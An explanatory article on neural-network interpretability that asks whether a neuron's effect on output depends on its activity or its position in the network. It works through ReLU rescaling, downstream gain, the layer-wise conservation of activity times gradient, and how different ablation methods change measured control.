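# Whether a Neuron's Control over Network Behaviour Depends on Its Position or on Its Activity

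## What activity, position and control mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. It consists of many units, called neurons, each of which takes in numbers from other neurons and passes on one number, called its activity. A very active neuron can have no effect on the output because later parts of the network don't use its number, and a barely active one can have a large effect if later parts amplify it. To test whether a neuron's control over the network's behaviour depends on its activity or on its position, researchers change the neuron's number and measure how the output changes. Neuroscientists ask the same question about brains, and some of the vocabulary comes from them.

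### Neurons, layers and training

A neuron multiplies each incoming number x by a weight w, adds up the products together with a constant b (the bias), and applies a fixed function f to the total:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into 0. For example, a neuron with inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3, and a bias of 1 has a total of 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so it outputs 0. If the second input drops to 0, the total and the output are both 2. Other networks use the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps any total to a value between −1 and 1, or the SiLU, a smooth variant of ReLU that can output small negative values.

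Neurons are usually arranged in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs to the next. *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (Sejnowski and Lehky, 1987) describes a small network of this kind that estimates the curvature of a surface from its shading. It has 122 input units, 24 output units and 27 "hidden" units between them. Sejnowski and Lehky started with small random weights, showed the network 2,000 images of curved surfaces one at a time, and after each image changed the weights slightly to bring the output closer to the right answer. After about 40,000 presentations, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values.

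Training reduces the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Back-propagation computes this gradient by working backwards from the output, and training then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Back-propagation can also compute gradients with respect to neurons' activities. A neuron's downstream gain is the gradient of an output with respect to that neuron's activity, which is the change in the output per unit of change in the activity, for small changes on a given input.

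A network that chooses among options, such as the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet image collection or the possible next words of a sentence, gives each option a raw final score called a logit. The probability of an option is proportional to e raised to its logit, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. An option whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

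### Recurrent networks and transformers

In the shading network, numbers travel one way, from input to output. In a recurrent network the neurons also feed back into one another, so that the state at one moment depends on the state before it. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, worked with an echo state network, a recurrent network whose internal weights keep their random starting values while training sets only the weights to the output. Its activities follow the rule

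x(t) = (1 − α) x(t−1) + f(W_in u(t) + W x(t−1) + W_fb y(t−1))

where x(t) lists the activities of all the neurons at step t, u is the external input, y is the network's own output, α is the rate at which old activity leaks away, and the W's are tables of weights. The output is a weighted sum of the activities and the input. In the network that Fakhar and colleagues studied, 36 neurons with tanh functions learned to continue a chaotic time series. Each neuron affects the output directly, through its own output weight, and also indirectly, through the other neurons at later steps. There are no layers among the 36, so a neuron's position there has little to do with depth.

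Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. This vector is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it as a running sum of everything the components have produced so far. Layer i adds the outputs of its attention block and its feed-forward block, or MLP, to the stream from layer i−1. Attention carries information from one token to another, while the MLP works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model computes the logits from the final state of the stream.

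The neurons of a transformer are the hidden units of its MLPs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes such a neuron as adding its activity times one fixed vector to the residual stream. If the vector is v, an activity of 3 adds 3v and an activity of −3 adds −3v. Activity can be strongly negative in many recent models because they compute it as the product of a gate and a second weighted sum that can have either sign. In these models, a neuron is inactive when its activity is near zero, and a large negative activity is a strong response. What the neuron adds stays in the stream, so it can reach the logits directly, and every later layer can also use and transform it.

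### Activity, position and control

Activity is the number a neuron outputs on a given input, or a summary of that number over many inputs. The choice of summary can change which neurons rank as most active. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 on every input, and another outputs 10 on one input in twenty and 0 on the rest. The first neuron has the higher average activity (1 versus 0.5), but the second has the higher peak (10 versus 1) and the higher variance (4.75 versus 0). Where activities can be negative, an average can also make an active neuron look inactive, since a neuron that outputs 5 half of the time and −5 the other half averages zero. A finding that activity does not predict control therefore applies only to the summary of activity that was used.

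A neuron's position is where it sits in the network: its depth, its outgoing connections and the routes from it to the output. The weights are fixed after training, so a neuron's position is the same for every input, while its activity varies. Downstream gain is how strongly the output responds to the neuron. It also depends on the weights, but it varies with the input because a later ReLU neuron outputs zero when its total input is negative. If "position" meant gain, the claim that position determines control would be close to a tautology. Defining position by the wiring alone gives the claim content, because it then implies that someone could inspect the weights and pick out the neurons that matter before measuring any effect.

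Control is how much a stated behaviour of the network changes when a neuron's output changes in a stated way:

control = B(a) − B(a′)

Here B is the behaviour, a is the neuron's actual activity, and a′ is the value an experimenter substitutes for it. The usual intervention is ablation, which replaces the activity with a fixed or borrowed value, such as zero or the neuron's average.

A neuron's control is always control over some chosen behaviour B. Arora and colleagues tested a language model on sentences such as "The parents", which should be followed by "are" rather than "is", and defined the behaviour as the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. A neuron that raises both logits by 2 has considerable control over the logit of "are" but none over the difference. Accuracy is a coarser measure. If ablating a neuron reduces the difference from 5 to 1, the model still chooses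 the correct verb, so the neuron has no control over accuracy on that input.

Fakhar and colleagues similarly distinguish a network's output from a score for that output. They compare a network to an orchestra, where one can ask how much each player adds to the quality of the performance or which sounds each player produced. A player who makes many mistakes adds plenty of sound but lowers the quality. They measured contributions to the output signal and left open whether the neurons that contribute most to the signal also contribute most to performance.

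Whether a unit controls a language model's answer can depend on the question. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, looked at two features that both respond to the word "green". (A feature here is a unit of a second network trained to imitate the model's MLPs, so the case concerns neurons only by analogy.) When they asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", and suppressing the second had no effect. But when they asked for the hex value of green, the code that web pages use for a colour, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

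Some findings hold for more than one network behaviour. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, computed how much each hidden neuron of an image classifier contributes to three targets: the highest logit, the sum of the several highest logits, and the entropy of the output, which measures how undecided the network is. For all three, the contributions were concentrated in fewer places in the image than the activities were. They also point out that control can be positive or negative, even in a ReLU network, where activities are never negative. A highly active neuron can lower the chosen logit.

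### Receptive and projective fields

The idea that a neuron's activity doesn't fully show what it does goes back to the shading network. In 1962 the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that single neurons in the visual cortex of cats respond better to bars and edges at particular angles than to spots of light. Most researchers concluded that these neurons detect the boundaries of objects. They inferred the neurons' function from their receptive fields, the patterns of input that drive them.

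Most of the 27 hidden units in the shading network developed receptive fields like those of the cortical cells. The units could not have been learning to find edges, because Sejnowski and Lehky had kept sharp boundaries out of the training images. Their role in the network became clear only from their connections to the output units. Some units had strong connections that distinguished the direction in which the surface curved most but hardly distinguished convex from concave, while others showed the reverse pattern. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, a later *Nature* paper on the same network, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) called the connections a neuron makes with neurons at subsequent stages its "projective field" and argued that one cannot easily deduce a neuron's function from its receptive field alone.

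Melander and colleagues build on this pair of terms. In their account, a neuron's contribution to the output combines its receptive field with its projective field, and its activity reflects only the receptive field. This is a good reason to expect activity to be an unreliable measure of control, but it doesn't show that position is a better one. Lehky and Sejnowski were asking what a unit computes, and two units can compute different things yet have equal control over the output. A unit can also have a clear projective field and still be dispensable because other units do the same job. In the shading network, about 20 hidden units were enough for the best performance, and the extra units, which developed no pattern of connections, could be removed without any loss.

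Jones and Kording (2019) argue in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question* that when neuroscientists say a neuron "represents" or "encodes" something, they suggest that it helps to cause behaviour, although they have usually only recorded its activity. A typical recording covers a tiny proportion of the neurons in a brain, so any link between a recorded neuron and a behaviour could be due to neurons that nobody recorded. According to Jones and Kording, a causal role is more believable if the activity correlates with the stimulus and the behaviour, if the behaviour disappears when experimenters inactivate the neurons (necessity) and appears when they activate them (sufficiency), and if parallel pathways do not show the same activity. They describe such experiments as rare, but in an artificial network they are routine because an experimenter can record every neuron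 and set any of them to any value.

### Three testable forms of the question

The question matters in practice because people often label, monitor or prune neurons by what makes them fire. Labels can miss what a neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the output both for a password-cracking tool named John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes a "Titanic" neuron that seemed to have unrelated functions. The labelling tool had looked only at the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. In monitoring, a neuron that fires on harmful text can serve as an alarm even if it has no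 control over what the model writes, but switching it off can prevent the text only if it does have control. For pruning, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero in the expert blocks (MLPs that the model switches on selectively) of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that activity carries information about control, at least in that model.

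The claim that position matters and activity does not is thus a hypothesis, and it breaks up into three questions that experiments can answer:

1. If one ranks a network's neurons by activity, and ranks them again by the effect of ablating them, do the two rankings agree?
2. Does a ranking by position agree with the ranking by ablation?
3. Among neurons with the same activity, do those in different positions differ in control?

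If the neurons near a network's output were both the most active and the best connected, activity and position would each predict the effect of ablation, and neither ranking would show which was responsible. Comparing equally active neurons would help separate the two. A difference in control between them would show that position matters, but not that activity doesn't. Showing that would require comparing neurons in similar positions and finding that the more active ones had no more control than the rest.

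## How activity and downstream connections combine

In a linear network, where every neuron passes on its total input unchanged, a neuron's control is the change an experimenter makes to its activity multiplied by its downstream gain. ReLU networks follow the same rule as long as the change doesn't switch any later neuron on or off.

### The product relation

Suppose an experimenter lowers a neuron's activity by 1 in a linear network. If the neuron connects to a later neuron with weight 2, the later neuron's total falls by 2. If that one connects to the output with weight 3, the output falls by 6. A chain of connections like this is a route. When a neuron has several routes to the output, their effects add up. A further route with weights 4 and −1 would raise the output by 4, which leaves a net fall of 2. The gain g is therefore a sum over routes:

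g = sum over all routes of (the product of the weights along the route)

In this case g = (2 × 3) + (4 × −1) = 2. The gain of a linear network is the same at every activity, so replacing the activity a with a′ changes the output y in proportion:

control = y(a) − y(a′) = (a − a′) × g

If the neuron's activity is 5 and its average activity is 4, zero ablation lowers the output by 10, while mean ablation lowers it by only 2. A neuron whose activity never varies has no control under mean ablation, however large its gain. Mozer and Smolensky pointed out in *Skeletonization* (1988) that a constant bias could replace such a unit.

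The number of routes grows very quickly with depth. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, put it at around 10⁵³ for ResNet18, a common image classifier. Back-propagation finds the gain without listing the routes, because it computes the whole sum in one backward pass.

### Two neurons that swap activities

Suppose a network has one input, two hidden neurons A and B, and one output. Neuron A has an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.01, while B has an incoming weight of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 50. When the input is 1, their activities are 10 and 0.1, and the output is 10 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.1. Zero-ablating A lowers the output by 0.1 and zero-ablating B lowers it by 5, so A has one-fiftieth of B's control over the output despite being 100 times as active.

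If A's weights change to 0.1 and 1, and B's weights change to 10 and 0.5, the activities swap, so A outputs 0.1 and B outputs 10. The effects of ablation are still 0.1 and 5, and the network still gives the same output for every input. The table adds three more versions of this network that compute the same function.

| Version | A: weights in, out | B: weights in, out | Activities of A and B | Effects of ablating A and B |
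|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 0.01 | 0.1, 50 | 10 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 5 |
| Activities swapped | 0.1, 1 | 10, 0.5 | 0.1 and 10 | 0.1 and 5 |
| Incoming weights set to 1 | 1, 0.1 | 1, 5 | 1 and 1 | 0.1 and 5 |
| Outgoing weights set to 1 | 0.1, 1 | 5, 1 | 0.1 and 5 | 0.1 and 5 |
| Incoming and outgoing weights equal | 0.32, 0.32 | 2.24, 2.24 | 0.32 and 2.24 | 0.1 and 5 |

In the original network, ranking the neurons by outgoing weight correctly puts B first, while ranking them by activity wrongly puts A first. After the swap, only the ranking by activity is correct. With the incoming weights at 1, the neurons are equally active, so the difference in control comes entirely from the outgoing weights. With the outgoing weights at 1, it comes entirely from activity.

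### Rescaling in ReLU networks

The same thing happens in ReLU networks, because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive c. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c multiplies its activity by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c then cancels the change exactly. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) used this symmetry in *Path-SGD* to argue that training methods should treat all such versions of a network alike. In the example, the swap uses c = 0.01 for A and c = 100 for B.

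Neither raw activity nor outgoing weight alone determines a neuron's control in a ReLU network. Rescaling the weights can give an active neuron any positive activity, or make its outgoing weights arbitrarily large or small, without changing the network's behaviour. Downstream gain alone doesn't determine control either, because it shrinks by a factor of c whenever the rescaling increases activity by a factor of c.

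*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) tested how much rescaling can change which neurons variance-based pruning keeps. This method removes the neurons whose activity varies least. In small image classifiers with 256 neurons before the final layer, Asiaee multiplied each neuron's activity by a random factor c between 0.01 and 100 and divided its outgoing weights by c. The logits changed by less than 0.00001. For each pruning method, Asiaee compared the half of the neurons it would keep before the rescaling with the half it would keep afterward. The comparison used the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in at least one. Variance-based pruning scored 0.35, barely above the 0.33 expected from two random halves, and ranking by weight magnitude scored 0.36. Ranking by variance times the squared size of the outgoing weights scored 1, because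 rescaling multiplies the variance by c² and divides the squared weights by c², so their product stays the same.

Rescaling does not change the product of the weights along a complete route from input to output. *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) writes a ReLU network's output as a sum over these routes. In a network without biases, each route contributes its input value times the product of its weights, provided that every neuron on it is active. In every version of the example, the product is 0.1 for A's route and 5 for B's. A defender of the position hypothesis could therefore count a neuron's incoming connections as part of its position, but their weights also help to set the neuron's activity, so a measure that includes them no longer separates position from activity.

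The symmetry depends on the activation function. *Flat oceans* (2026) checked it on trained networks and used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, as a control. The same change of weights altered the GELU network's outputs. Tanh also lacks the symmetry, since doubling its input doesn't double its output. The echo state network that Fakhar and colleagues studied uses tanh, so its activities can't be rescaled in this way.

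Many language models allow a partial version of this rescaling. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists the parts of a transformer where rescaling is exact, including SwiGLU, an MLP design in which a neuron's activity is a gate times a second weighted sum. The gate has to stay as it is, but one can multiply the weights of the second sum by c and divide the neuron's write vector (the vector it adds to the residual stream) by c. Because the activity is linear in the second sum, c can even be −1, which reverses the signs of both the activity and the write vector. The sign of such a neuron's activity is therefore a matter of convention unless one also looks at what the neuron writes.

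*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) scores each neuron by multiplying the size of its activity by the length of its write vector. Rescaling doesn't affect this score, but the score covers only the first step of the neuron's routes to the output. Mozer and Smolensky had already explained why large outgoing weights need not have much impact. The weights' effects can cancel, the units they feed can already be near their maximum output, or those units may have weak connections onward. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) found such cancellation for an active neuron in a trained digit classifier.

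### Closed gates

When a ReLU neuron's weighted inputs and bias sum to a negative number, its output doesn't respond to small changes in its inputs, so routes through it add nothing to the gain of earlier neurons. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a ReLU with a bias of −10, whose gradient is zero whenever its input is below 10.

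Suppose a neuron with activity a feeds this ReLU with weight 2, and the ReLU feeds the output with weight 4. The output is then

y = 4 × ReLU(2a − 10)

When a is 3, the ReLU's total input is −4, so the output and the neuron's gain are both 0, and zero ablation has no effect. But the ReLU becomes active once a exceeds 5, and raising a to 8 produces an output of 24. The neuron therefore has no control over the output if the experimenter removes it or changes its activity slightly, but has considerable control if the experimenter raises its activity far enough.

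Removing a neuron can also open the gate of a later ReLU. Suppose a neuron with activity 3 feeds a ReLU through a weight of −2, and the ReLU's other inputs and bias add up to 5. The total is −1, so the gate is closed and the neuron's gain is zero. Ablating the neuron raises the total to 5, and with an outgoing weight of 4 the output rises from 0 to 20, although the change predicted by activity times gain is zero.

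When the gate is open, activity times gain can overestimate the effect of zero ablation. In the network with the bias of −10, the gain is 8 when a is 8, so the predicted drop in output is 64. The actual drop is 24, because the gate closes when the activity falls to 5 and further reductions have no effect. One solution is to average the gain over the whole change, which is the idea behind integrated gradients. Here the gain is 0 for activities from 0 to 5 and 8 from 5 to 8, so the average is 3 and the predicted drop is 8 × 3 = 24, which is correct.

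For a ReLU network, the product relation is exact only while no gate that affects the output opens or closes. Small changes in a neuron's activity usually meet this condition, but ablation is often a large change and may not.

### What a whole layer adds up to

Depth is part of a neuron's position, but in a ReLU network without biases, activity times gradient adds up to the same total in every layer. By this measure, layers close to the output have no more total control than earlier ones, even though fewer layers separate them from the result.

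To see why, start with the last hidden layer. Each neuron's gain there is its weight to the output, so the activities times the gains add up to the output by definition. Now take any two adjacent hidden layers. Let k index the neurons of the earlier layer and j those of the later one, and let s be 1 for an open gate and 0 for a closed one. The later activities and the earlier gains are

aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ wⱼₖaₖ  and  gₖ = Σⱼ wⱼₖsⱼgⱼ

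Substituting the first expression into the later layer's total and changing the order of the sums gives

Σⱼ aⱼgⱼ = Σⱼ sⱼgⱼ Σₖ wⱼₖaₖ = Σₖ aₖ Σⱼ wⱼₖsⱼgⱼ = Σₖ aₖgₖ

The two layers therefore have the same total, and repeating the step shows that this holds for every layer back to the input. In the example with A and B, the hidden layer's total is 0.1 + 5 = 5.1. The single input has a value of 1 and a gradient of 5.1, so its total is also 1 × 5.1 = 5.1.

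Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, proved a more general version for weights. They scored each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, and showed that the scores have the same sum across any set of weights that exactly separates the input from the output. This explained what they called layer-collapse, in which a pruning algorithm deletes an entire layer and leaves the network untrainable. If every layer has the same total score, the weights in a large layer have lower scores on average, so an algorithm that removes the lowest-scoring weights takes most of them from the largest layer.

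The identity means that each neuron in a narrow layer contributes more to the output on average. If the output is 12, the neurons in a layer of 3 contribute an average of 4 each, while those in a layer of 120 contribute an average of 0.1. A neuron in a bottleneck should therefore matter more than one in a wide layer, whether the bottleneck comes early or late.

The identity limits only the sum of the signed contributions. Contributions of 100 and −95 add up to 5, as do 3 and 2, but ablating one neuron in the first pair can change the output far more. Neurons in later layers could still have larger or smaller individual effects than those in earlier layers if positive and negative contributions cancel to different degrees in each layer.

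In a network with biases, an early layer and a late layer can have different totals simply because different biases lie between them and the output. Tanaka and colleagues give a version of the equality that includes biases, in which the output equals a layer's total plus each later bias times its own gradient. In the network with the closed gate, when a is 8, the neuron's activity times gain is 64 and the later bias contributes −10 × 4 = −40, so the output is 24.

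Transformers depart from the identity in more ways. Information can bypass a layer's MLP neurons through the residual stream, so those neurons don't separate the input from the output. Most transformers also contain normalisation steps such as LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean from a set of numbers and divides them by their spread. Doubling the numbers leaves the result almost unchanged, so the products of their activity and gradient add up to nearly zero. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) derived the exact fraction of the total that survives the step backwards through LayerNorm. It is about a hundred-thousandth when the variance of the numbers is 1 and the small constant that prevents division by zero is 0.00001. They showed that attention generally changes the total too.

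### Where activity does predict control

If a neuron's activity is 0 on some input, zero ablation has no effect on that input, whatever the network or the neuron's position, because it replaces 0 with 0. Suppose B's incoming weight were −0.1 and the network used ReLU. On an input of 1, B would output 0, and zero ablation would do nothing despite B's outgoing weight of 50. Raising B's activity to 1 would increase the output by 50. Mean ablation could also have an effect, since B's average over other inputs might not be 0. Conversely, a neuron can be active but have no downstream effect. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) constructs such neurons by giving them arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, which leaves the network's function unchanged.

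The claim that activity doesn't matter is therefore false as a general rule about zero ablation. It could still hold approximately among active neurons, where the ranking depends on whether activity or gain varies more. If activities differ by a factor of 2 and gains by a factor of 1,000, the gains will largely determine which neurons have the most control.

Rescaling shows that activity can fail to predict control, but not that it usually does, because training doesn't set the scale of each neuron at random. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves that gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, preserves the difference between the sum of each neuron's squared incoming weights and the sum of its squared outgoing weights. For A in the original example, this difference is about 100. Gradient flow that started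 from small weights would keep it close to 0. The last row of the table shows such a case, and there the more active neuron also has more control. Practical training takes larger steps and often uses other update rules, so it need not keep this balance. When neurons have many inputs, their activity also depends on how well the input matches their weights.

Asiaee's results for a network left at its trained scale are consistent with a useful role for activity. In ResNet-56, an image classifier, Asiaee pruned some of the 64 channels that feed the final layer, without retraining. Keeping the half with the most variable activity gave an accuracy of 52.6%, compared with 53.4% when the ranking also used the outgoing weights. With a quarter of the channels left, the figures were 28.6% and 28.4%. The outgoing weights therefore added almost nothing to the ranking by activity. However, all of these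 channels sit at the same depth and connect directly to the output, so the comparison does not show whether activity would work as well across layers.

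## Measuring control by switching off one neuron

An experimenter can test whether the most active neurons in a network also have the most control by ablating many neurons one at a time and ranking them by the effect. The experimenter must first choose a behaviour, a set of inputs, a measure of activity, a replacement value and a number of repeats, and each choice can change the result.

### Choosing the behaviour, the inputs and the number of repeats

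The score used to measure the behaviour must be able to rise or fall when part of the network is switched off. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, switched off the 144 attention heads of the language model GPT-2 small one at a time. An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention block. The model got 0% of a set of addition problems right and 99.5% of a set of word-copying problems. Switching off a head could not lower the first score, and the model's confidence could change greatly without affecting the second. The logarithm of the probability of the correct answer still varied on both tasks, so Huang used that instead.

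Ablation can also have little effect on a token's probability when that probability is already close to 1. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested four models that write out their reasoning before they answer a maths problem. The reasoning usually states the answer, so the right tokens are almost certain by the time a model repeats it as the final answer. In two of the models, Mishra pruned the heads that seemed least important for the final answer. This left accuracy 27.6 and 32.2 points lower than pruning the same number of heads that seemed least important for the reasoning text.

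Experimenters should select neurons on one set of inputs and measure their effects on another, because the largest effects in any sample are partly due to chance. Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying examples and tested them on 100 other examples. On average, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.412, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers.

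Random controls need many draws because a few units have very large effects. Mishra ablated three random early heads in a model with 7 billion parameters. Two of the ablations changed accuracy by less than 2 points, and the third lowered it by 45.4 points. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compared chosen sets of neurons with up to 320 random sets of the same size, and the spread of the random results kept growing with more draws.

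The replacement also has to be made to the right number. Huang found a program that zeroed part of an attention block's output after the block had already mixed the heads together. Its results correlated at only 0.057 with those of a corrected version, and the two versions shared none of their top five heads. For an MLP neuron, the right number is its activity before the network multiplies it by the write vector.

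Ablating neurons one at a time takes a lot of computation. One of Mishra's smaller models has 250,880 MLP neurons, so testing each of them on 128 inputs would take about 32 million runs. Researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead, a method called attribution patching.

### Measures of activity

The table compares five measures of activity for three imaginary neurons on ten inputs. Firing frequency is the share of inputs on which a neuron's activity is not zero.

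| | Constant neuron | Rare neuron | Alternating neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | 8 every time | 20 once, 0 nine times | 3 five times, −3 five times |
| Length of write vector | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Mean | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Maximum | 8 | 20 | 3 |
| Variance | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Firing frequency | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Average size of activity × length of write vector | 4 | 2 | 12 |

The constant neuron ranks first by mean activity and last by variance. The mean includes output that stays the same for every input, while variance measures only how much the output changes between inputs. Only those changes can carry information about the input.

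The maximum depends on a single input and tends to rise as the experimenter tries more inputs. Firing frequency ignores how strongly a neuron fires, and it depends on the threshold. If only activities above 5 counted as firing, the alternating neuron would never fire. In a model with smooth activation functions, few activities are exactly zero, so the experimenter has to pick a threshold.

Rescaling doesn't affect the last measure in the table, but that measure includes part of the neuron's position. Even if it predicted control well, that would not show that activity alone predicts control.

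### Choosing the replacement value

Each kind of ablation asks a different question about the neuron:

- Zero ablation asks what the network would do if the neuron output nothing.
- Mean ablation asks what it would do if the neuron always gave its average output.
- Resample ablation asks what it would do if the neuron responded to some other input, chosen at random.
- Counterfactual ablation asks what it would do if the neuron responded to a matched input that has a different correct answer.

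*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactual ablation with pairs such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table". A neuron that responds to tables is equally active on both inputs, so swapping its activities between them has no effect, even if the model relies heavily on that neuron to process the sentence. The activity of a neuron that responds to plural subjects differs between the two inputs, so swapping it may change the verb the model predicts.

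If each of the three imaginary neurons has a downstream gain of 1 in a linear network, the average size of the change in output is:

| Replacement | Constant neuron | Rare neuron | Alternating neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Mean | 0 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Value from a random input | 0 | 3.6 | 3 |

Zero ablation ranks the constant neuron first and the rare neuron last, and mean ablation reverses the order. The figures for zero ablation are simply the average sizes of the activities. When gains are equal, zero ablation therefore ranks neurons by activity by definition. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a head's output into its average and the variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. For a neuron in a linear network, the average squared change in the output is

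- zero ablation: (mean² + variance) × gain²
- mean ablation: variance × gain²
- resample ablation: 2 × variance × gain²

An experiment that compares average activity with zero ablation, or variance with mean ablation, should therefore find some agreement even if gains are unrelated to activity. Comparing average activity with mean ablation has the opposite problem, because neurons like the constant one have high activity but no measured control. An experimenter could avoid these problems by raising every neuron's activity by the same small amount, but that would measure gain rather than the effect of the neuron's existing activity. Another option is to scale the activity down in steps.

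### Ablation and unfamiliar states

An ablation can put a network into a state it never normally enters. For example, the constant neuron never outputs 0, and the rare neuron never outputs its mean of 2. Resample ablation uses only values that the neuron takes, but those values can conflict with activity in the rest of the network. If one neuron's activity comes from a sentence with a singular subject and the others respond to a plural one, later layers receive a combination that ordinary text may never produce. Counterfactual ablation reduces such conflicts by keeping most of the input the same. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push a network's internal states outside their usual range. This can be harmless or distort the result, depending on how the later layers respond.

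Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which ablation does damage. Deletion removes information about the input, and "spoofing" inserts false or incoherent information. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replaced each component's output with the constant that did the least damage. They tested this on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using sentences that mention two people and end with one of them giving something to the other. For the median component, the damage was only 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling and 33% of that from mean ablation. On this account, most of what the usual methods measured was spoofing. Zero ablation also agreed least with counterfactual ablation about which components mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation.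 (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.)

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, ablated random halves of the neurons in the attention layers of several models. In the language model Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 50% with mean ablation, to 48% with zero ablation, and to between 18% and 27% with resampling. The lowest figure came from replacement activities recorded on text written by another language model, so using fluent text didn't prevent the damage. The gap between resampling and the other two methods was much smaller in an image classifier, where accuracy fell from 80% to 49% with zero or mean ablation and to 39% with resampling.

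Li and Janson point out that suitable pairs of inputs for counterfactual ablation are hard to construct for many behaviours. Because the two inputs share most of their content, the replacement value can also preserve useful information, in which case the measurement understates the neuron's control.

### Does the replacement value change the results?

Han and colleagues compared three methods in the language model Qwen2.5-32B. For each of 46 tasks, they used attribution patching to find the most important 0.1% of neurons. They then ablated these neurons while the model did other tasks, either in the same domain (such as two kinds of arithmetic) or in a different one. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

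| Domain of the neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 and 0.4 | 6.2 and 0.6 | 8.5 and 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 and 2.7 | 8.0 and 0.6 | 6.2 and 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 and 3.6 | 1.8 and 0.6 | 3.7 and 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 and 1.5 | 1.9 and 0.6 | 1.5 and 0.6 |

Every method supports the main finding that neurons matter more for tasks in their own domain, but the size of the effect varies greatly between methods. For physical reasoning, the fall is eight times as large with counterfactual ablation as with mean ablation. Han and colleagues expected counterfactual ablation to have the largest effects because it steers the model towards a wrong answer. The test also favoured it because attribution patching selects neurons by their estimated counterfactual effect.

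In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared zero and mean ablation in five language models with up to 4 billion parameters. They ablated each task's circuit, the set of units a model appears to rely on for that task, and measured the loss of accuracy on every task. They then correlated the losses under the two methods. The correlation was 0.97 for circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks. For circuits of individual neurons, it was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they found the circuits. It rose to between 0.91 and 0.98 when they kept only neurons that recurred in at least 75% or 85% of a task's examples.

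Zero and mean ablation agree less in models whose average activities are far from zero. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ablated the 1% of units (single entries of the residual stream, not MLP neurons) that responded most strongly to each of 67 grammatical patterns. In five models, where the average activity was almost zero, the accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT2-XL, whose averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. The selected units also stood out from random units much less under mean ablation. Across the seven models tested, zero ablation lowered accuracy by 7.61 points for the selected units and 1.68 for random units, while mean ablation lowered it by 7.88 and 5.82.

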